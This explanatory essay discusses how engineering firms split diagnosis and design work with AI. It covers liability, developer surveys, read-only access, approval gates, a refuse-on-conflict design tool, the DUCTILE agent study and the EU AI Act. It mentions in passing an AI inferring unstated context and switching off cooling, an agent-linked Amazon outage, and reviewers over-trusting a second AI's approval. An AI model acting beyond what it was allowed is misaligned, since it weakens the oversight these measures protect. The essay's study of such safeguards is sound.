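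Suppose the AI undersizes a chiller because it used the wrong peak load, and the engineer seals the design without recalculating the load. If competent engineers normally do that calculation, the engineer is probably liable. Legal experts told the ACEC Research Institute that liability comes from relying on AI output without proper review, not from the AI's mistake itself. But if a careful engineer would also have missed the error, the engineer may not be negligent, and the owner could be left with a bad chiller and nobody to pay for it. Holding the engineer responsible therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will answer for the harm.

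Liability for a missed fault depends first on what the engineer agreed to look for. Suppose the owner hires an engineer to inspect the office building's pipes, and the engineer's AI tool misses corrosion above the server room. The pipe bursts and causes $400,000 of damage. If the tool could not inspect that stretch of pipe and the engineer reported it as sound anyway, the engineer would struggle to defend the report. The engineer would have a much better defence if the corrosion was inside the pipe and the contract covered only a visual inspection.

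The engineer's position is worse if the tool did flag the pipe and the engineer ignored it. The flag leaves a dated record that the owner's lawyers can find. An engineer who has seen many false alarms might reasonably grow impatient with flags, but a court would be considering a flag that was correct. The ACEC Research Institute's interviewees advised firms to record their engineering judgement, including which assumptions they accepted or rejected, without documenting every exchange with an AI. A sentence explaining why the engineer dismissed a flag might be enough.

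Engineers may also face claims for not using AI. The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) Research Institute warns that people may later ask why a firm did not use an AI review. The law firm Clark Hill notes in *Navigating the AI Revolution* that the standard of care depends largely on the state of the art and prevailing practice, both of which are changing fast. Trade bodies are wary of speeding up this change. ACEC states that its own AI guidelines do not establish any part of the standard of care, according to Insurance Journal's *5 Evolving Trends Shaping Architects and Engineers Coverage* (2025).

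A formula that the US judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 gives a rough idea of when leaving out a precaution might look careless:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

An AI scan of the pipes might cost $600, including the time spent on false alarms, and a burst might cost $400,000. If the scan cuts the chance of a burst from 3% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $400,000, or $8,000, and skipping it would be hard to justify. If it cuts the chance only to 2.9%, it prevents an expected loss of $400 and isn't worth the money. Courts judge professionals mainly by what their competent peers do, so this calculation suggests only how the legal standard may change.

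These pressures favour using AI for diagnosis sooner than for design. An extra check that finds a corroded pipe protects the engineer, while an AI-generated chiller design is one more thing the engineer must verify and defend. But liability can also lead a firm that fears a record of ignored flags to investigate every false alarm at its client's expense, or to not run the tool at all.

Faults can also go unnoticed where no engineer is involved. A facilities manager who watches an AI dashboard may have no engineering licence and may not have sealed any documents, and the supplier's terms may exclude liability for missed alarms. If a pipe corrodes and the dashboard shows no warning, the owner may find that nobody had agreed to look for the fault.

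## Where engineers, firms and regulators set the limit

Licensing rules determine who is responsible for a sealed design, but they mostly leave engineers and their employers to decide how to divide daily work between engineers and AI. Researchers have asked software developers, few of whom need a licence, how they would divide theirs.

### What software developers would hand over

A 2025 survey asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle. Of the 8,000 people invited, 1,193 responded, and 860 of the responses were valid. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) derived 35 guidelines from these answers in *What Should I Do?*. In August and September 2026, they showed the guidelines to 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer. These developers rated the guidelines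 for the kinds of work they had recently done, and said whether each one was clear, whether it applied to their work and whether they wanted to adopt it.

| Guideline (shortened) | Would adopt it |
|---|---|
| Use AI to diagnose problems and make sense of unfamiliar code, with links to its sources | 98% |
| Use AI to explore design alternatives and their trade-offs | 95% |
| Use AI to write changes in small steps, and hold important ones for human approval | 94% |
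| Bar AI from changing live systems, critical infrastructure or security settings on its own | 86% |
| Bar AI from making or finalising important design and planning decisions | 84% |
| Bar AI from making or finalising decisions critical to security or performance | 84% |

The percentages leave out people who answered "unsure", who gave 6% of all ratings.

The same group of developers rated the two design guidelines, so their answers must overlap. If everyone had given a definite answer to both, the share who wanted AI to explore designs but not to decide on them would be at least:

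95% + 84% − 100% = 79%

If 6% were unsure about each guideline, the minimum falls to about 68%. Either way, most of these developers would let AI propose solutions but not decide on them, and few would limit it to diagnosis.

The 95% covers different ways of working. Some developers described having AI generate several options, which resembles a list of remedies, and then choosing one themselves. Others would have it draft the whole design, which is close to a finished proposal, and refine the draft with expert review. The survey doesn't show how many of the 95% wanted each.

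The guideline on design decisions also combines several prohibitions, including one against AI inferring unstated requirements. An AI system in the office building would break this rule if it assumed that nobody works at weekends and switched the cooling off. Nearly all the developers (98%) wanted AI to ask for clarification instead of acting on missing or inferred context, but one warned that too many questions interrupt work and that AI should ask according to the risk.

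A minority wanted AI to decide more. One developer thought AI could make logistical decisions much better and leave the creative work to people. Another wanted agents to have their own identities and access to live systems, as long as a human stayed in control. But people can also reject a prohibition because they find its wording too strong or too broad, so the 16% who would not adopt the design rule do not necessarily all want AI to choose the architecture.

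The sample is a weak guide to developers in general. At Microsoft and GitHub, 332 of the 4,000 people invited responded (8.3%), and the researchers kept 217 of those responses. An engineering leader at Pfizer passed the survey on to staff, so the response rate there is unknown, and only 41 responses were usable. Four other companies the researchers approached did not take part. People with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to answer. Most importantly, the survey measured what developers want, not whether the guidelines lead to better software, and developers who endorse a rule may still skip it when a deadline is close.

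*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, April 2026) uses the same 860 responses from 2025, so it cannot independently confirm the result, but it describes the tools developers want in more detail. Of the 353 who wrote a substantive answer about development work, 19.5% wanted help finding root causes. The tool would gather logs, offer competing explanations and give a confidence level for each. If one explanation held up when checked, the tool would go beyond diagnosis and propose a narrow repair and a test for it, but no change could take effect until a person had reviewed it.

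The April study calls this division "bounded delegation". Developers set part of the boundary because they find the tools unreliable, and that part may move as models improve. They set the rest because they are accountable for the work and feel that it is theirs, and they kept to it even for tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. Employers have good reason to consider accountability and ownership when they design jobs, but these matter less to a client, who may care mainly about whether the system works.

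Developers can usually undo a change, so people who design bridges or chillers might want a stricter limit. A postgraduate engineering course on autonomous systems at the University of Sydney has adopted a similar limit. Shakiba (2026) reports in *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* that the course's 87 students could have AI suggest alternatives, draft the plan and write code, but had to choose the scope, architecture and algorithms themselves. The rule is "delegate production and facilitation, not decision authority". The course still consists mostly of software work, and it shows that a teacher can organise work this way, but not that doing so produces better designs.

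### Read-only access

The simplest technical limit is to give a diagnostic AI read-only access to a system. One Microsoft developer would give AI no permission "to do anything but read and alert". In the office building, the AI could read temperatures and valve positions through its account on the building management system, but could not move a valve or stop a pump.

This limit holds even when the model reasons badly, because the control system rejects the command. A written instruction not to change anything is weaker, since the model may misread it or fail to follow it. In the later survey, a developer similarly said that approval steps should be "enforced by actual governance tools" and not by prompts.

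The main drawback of a read-only AI is that it can't test its own diagnosis. Stopping the chilled-water pumps shows whether a valve is leaking or a sensor is faulty, but a technician has to do it. If the technician comes three days later, a leak that wastes $8,000 a year will have cost about $66 more, which is a reasonable price for keeping the AI away from the controls. When a payment system is down, even a ten-minute wait may be too expensive.

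A firm can reduce this drawback by allowing specific tests. The building's operator could let the AI stop the pumps for 15 minutes at night and do nothing else. The software developers in the April study wanted AI to reproduce a fault in an isolated copy of the system, where a mistake would not reach customers, but few buildings have a copy accurate enough for such tests.

Read-only access doesn't stop a person from acting on an AI's wrong finding, which by Amazon's account is what happened in its March incident. It can also expose too much data. An AI that reads door-access records to work out when people use the building may see far more about individual tenants than it needs. In the later survey, 79% of developers said they would limit AI's access to personal and sensitive data to the minimum.

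### Several options and no winner

An AI can also present several remedies with their trade-offs without recommending one. Of the 223 developers who wrote about design in the April study, 27.8% wanted a tool like this. It would produce designs that differ in substance, ask about missing information and record why it added or dropped each option, but it "should not settle the final decision".

Leaving out the recommendation is harder than it sounds, because any total score creates a winner. Suppose the AI rates two remedies for the office building from 0 to 10, with invented figures. The new control sequence gets 10 for low cost and 4 for energy saved, while the new valve gets 8 and 7. If w is the weight on cost, and the rest of the weight goes to energy, the totals are:

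control sequence = 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w

new valve = 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w

The valve is the better option when w is below 0.6, and the control sequence is better when w is above 0.6. An AI that reports only the better option has chosen w for the owner. It would be more useful to report the 0.6 threshold, so that the owner can decide whether w should be above or below it.

Comparing options takes the engineer time, and more options take longer. An engineer who knows nothing about chillers may also need a recommendation more than a neutral table. If the list omits a remedy, the engineer can't see the omission and won't consider that remedy. For example, a list of three chillers from three manufacturers seems to offer a choice but leaves out the valve.

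Some developers in the April study complained that AI tools are brought in after people have narrowed their options, and that the tools return polished answers that reinforce the first idea. They wanted a tool that offers options only when asked and lets the engineer change the criteria or add candidates. This request fits the concern about design fixation, but it came from only about 18 people.

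### Refusing an impossible request

Most design tools return a result even when no design can meet the requirements. The engineer may get the nearest match and not notice which requirement it breaks. *A Property-Registry Contract for Retrieve-or-Refuse Thermal-Mechanical Lattice Search* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that refuses such requests and identifies the conflict.

Their tool selects lattices, which are porous structures made of one small repeating cell. Its catalogue has 1,397 cells and 19 materials, or 26,543 combinations. A language model translates the engineer's sentence into a list of constraints, and conventional software does the rest. If some combinations meet every constraint, the tool ranks them by the engineer's stated goals. If none does, it looks for the smallest sets of constraints that clash. A set S is a minimal conflict when:

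- no item in the catalogue meets every constraint in S
- at least one item meets all the remaining constraints if any one of them is removed from S.

Suppose the engineer for the office building asks for a chiller that provides 900 kW of cooling, fits through a 1.1-metre door and costs less than $450,000. Some chillers in the catalogue are powerful enough and others are narrow enough, but none is both. The capacity and width requirements form the minimal conflict. A bigger budget won't help because price is not part of the conflict, but the engineer can look into widening the door.

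This diagnoses the brief and leaves the remedy to the engineer. The tool also reports how much a requirement would have to change, which comes closer to recommending a remedy.

Yang and colleagues tested 64 requests, 16 of which were impossible. The tool refused all 16 and found a suitable item for each of the other 48. A search that always returned the nearest match answered the impossible requests too, so all 16 of those answers broke a requirement.

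Whether the tool's suggested changes worked depended on how it rounded numbers. The researchers took 216 impossible requests, changed each one as the tool advised and ran the search again. When the tool rounded limits to the nearest value, only 107 requests then had a solution. In one case, the best available cell had a relative density of 0.32503, but the tool advised a limit of 0.325, which excluded that cell. When the tool rounded every limit in the permissive direction, all 216 requests had a solution.

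Two reasonable rules for picking which requirements to relax disagreed in 119 of the 216 cases. Deciding what to give up is therefore a design choice, even when software has found the conflict correctly. An engineer can specify in advance that some requirements must not be relaxed. When density and cost were protected in this way, full diagnosis found an acceptable change in all 211 cases where one was possible.

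The tool explains conflicts only when a request has eight constraints or fewer, because it checks every combination of them. Eight constraints give 256 combinations, while the 34 in the quadcopter model described earlier would give about 17 billion. Faster methods exist, but this tool doesn't use them. A refusal also means only that no single chiller in the catalogue meets the constraints. Two small chillers side by side might still solve the office building's problem.

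A more serious failure occurs if the language model drops a requirement during translation. The search then runs without that requirement and may present an unsuitable part as a match. The tool prints the translated request before it gives an answer, so an engineer can catch the omission by reading it, much as a person inspects the engineering models before a solver runs. The researchers did not test whether engineers read the translated request, or whether they prefer a refusal to a part that nearly meets their requirements.

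### Letting an agent run trusted software

An engineer can also keep the AI from doing the calculations. In *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), an agent reads the company's written procedures, prepares the data and runs the engineering programs that the company has already verified. The programs do the calculations, and the engineer reviews the plan and judges the result.

The researchers tried this at GKN Aerospace in Sweden, where one of them works. The task was to prepare new loads for a strength analysis of a turbine rear structure, a part of a jet engine. Compared with the previous delivery, the data had a new file format, used imperial instead of metric units and named the connection points differently. The engine manufacturer also now required multiplying the forces in one direction by 1.04. A conventional script would fail on some of these differences. The changes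 to the units and forces are more dangerous, because a script could ignore them and produce plausible but wrong loads.

The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, handled all four differences correctly in ten separate runs. Two engineers also used it on the first part of the task, and both got the same correct result. One approved a plan and checked the output at the end, and the other asked for one step at a time.

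Ten successes out of ten are weaker evidence than they sound. With 95% confidence, the lowest true success rate that fits k successes in a row is:

lowest rate = 0.05^(1/k)

Ten successful runs in a row show, with 95% confidence, that an AI agent succeeds at least 74% of the time. Showing a rate of at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row, and 99% takes 299. The researchers recommend at least ten runs before a company starts using such an agent, and more for more critical tasks. The company also has to repeat the tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

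In another version of the test, the researchers told the agent to stop if the data did not match the procedure. It stopped every time before running the loads program and listed the four differences for the engineer. One instruction can therefore determine whether the agent reports a mismatch or resolves it. Converting units is safe to automate because the correct answer is clear. If the manufacturer had left it unclear whether the 1.04 was already in the data, stopping would be better, because a wrong guess could make the loads 4% wrong.

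Verified software will still give wrong results if the loads entered are wrong. The approach also depends on good documentation. During development, the researchers found that experienced engineers had been filling gaps in the written procedures from memory, and someone had to write those steps down. The agent had also failed in earlier attempts, partly because two company documents contradicted each other and partly because smaller models made mistakes.

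The researchers noticed that they were relying too much on the agent. They were more tempted to accept its output after a second AI had approved it, and they read the conclusion before examining the steps. They suggest planting errors in the agent's answers to keep engineers alert, as airports insert fictitious threats into baggage scans, but they have not tested this. The study covered only one fairly linear task, with no drawings or geometry, so it doesn't show that the method would work for choosing a design.

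### Approval before any change

Firms that let AI write a remedy can still require a person to approve it before it takes effect. This approval is the main safeguard in the case for letting AI write remedies, and the developers in the later survey largely supported it. For changes to computing infrastructure, 94% of them would have AI write the configuration and show a readable list of what would change before anything runs.

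AI can produce work faster than people can check and approve it. Suppose an agent drafts 40 changes a day and each needs 15 minutes of careful review, or ten hours in total. A reviewer who has four hours can check 16 properly and leave 24 waiting, or give each change six minutes, which keeps the approval step but removes much of its value.

Several developers raised this problem. One said people would not be able to keep up and teams should build good automated evaluations instead. Others have a second model review each change before a person sees it. A second model can catch mistakes, and 83% of developers would bar AI from certifying its own work. But the experience at GKN suggests that a person may check less carefully once another AI has approved something, so the model's review may replace some of the human review.

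Firms can save reviewers' time by matching approval to risk. Choudhuri and colleagues give the examples of a team in a regulated industry that requires sign-off for every change to a live system, and another team that lets agents make routine configuration fixes and refers the rest to a person. In the office building, the AI might change a fan schedule within agreed limits but need approval to change the pump control sequence. Someone has to set those limits in advance, and a change that looks routine may not be. For example, turning the fans off an hour early is harmless on most floors but causes problems in the server room.

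An approval step also only protects against actions that go through it. Amazon says its coding agent Kiro asks for authorisation by default, yet this did not prevent the December disruption. Choudhuri and colleagues warned in their April study that developers will work around an AI with too many restrictions. If an engineer pastes the building's data into a public chatbot because the approved one is too slow, none of the controls apply.

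Developers agreed less about labelling AI's contributions, although 81% would do it. Supporters thought reviewers check code better when they know AI wrote it. One opponent feared labels would weaken responsibility by giving developers the excuse "not my fault, AI wrote that!" A firm could avoid this by recording who approved each change as well as who or what wrote it.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

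The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes the two ways a system can qualify. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law covers and that needs a third-party assessment. A system is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if Annex III of the Act lists its use.

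Article 6(3) comes closest to separating systems that inform a decision from systems that make it. It exempts a system on the Annex III list that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by doing only a preparatory task for an assessment, but not if it profiles people, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

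This test depends on how much an output influences a decision, not on whether the AI is diagnosing or designing. An AI that collects pressure readings for an engineer is probably doing preparatory work. An AI that names one cause may heavily influence the decision even if it proposes no remedy. In the life-support experiment, some students accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid that recommended nothing. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, reflects this risk. It mentions automation bias, particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, and treats information and recommendations together.

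For infrastructure, the EU AI Act can be stricter about diagnosis than about design. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, Annex III covers safety components in the "management and operation" of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can count as a safety component if it is meant to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

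An AI that only monitors a gas network and raises alarms about leaks has a safety purpose, so it could well be high-risk. The operator could try to claim the Article 6(3) exemption, but a missed leak can kill people, and the alarms determine where repair crews go. An AI that designs the layout of a new gas main does not manage or operate anything, so this part of Annex III does not appear to cover it, though the layout must still satisfy other laws and the engineers who approve it. A firm that used AI only for diagnosis to avoid the Act's heaviest requirements might therefore find that they apply to diagnosis and not to design.

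The rules for products are similar. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) count safety components as one of the two main categories to consider for AI in machines and robots. An AI that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close could be a safety component. An AI that helped to design the arm would not be one, because it is not part of the finished robot. The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to the Annex III list, so the robot's maker could not use it by arguing that the AI only informs.

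These rules do not bind anyone yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

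The classification also remains open to argument. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until a court considers a case, a company that sells leak-detection software has to judge for itself whether an alarm informs a decision or in practice determines it.
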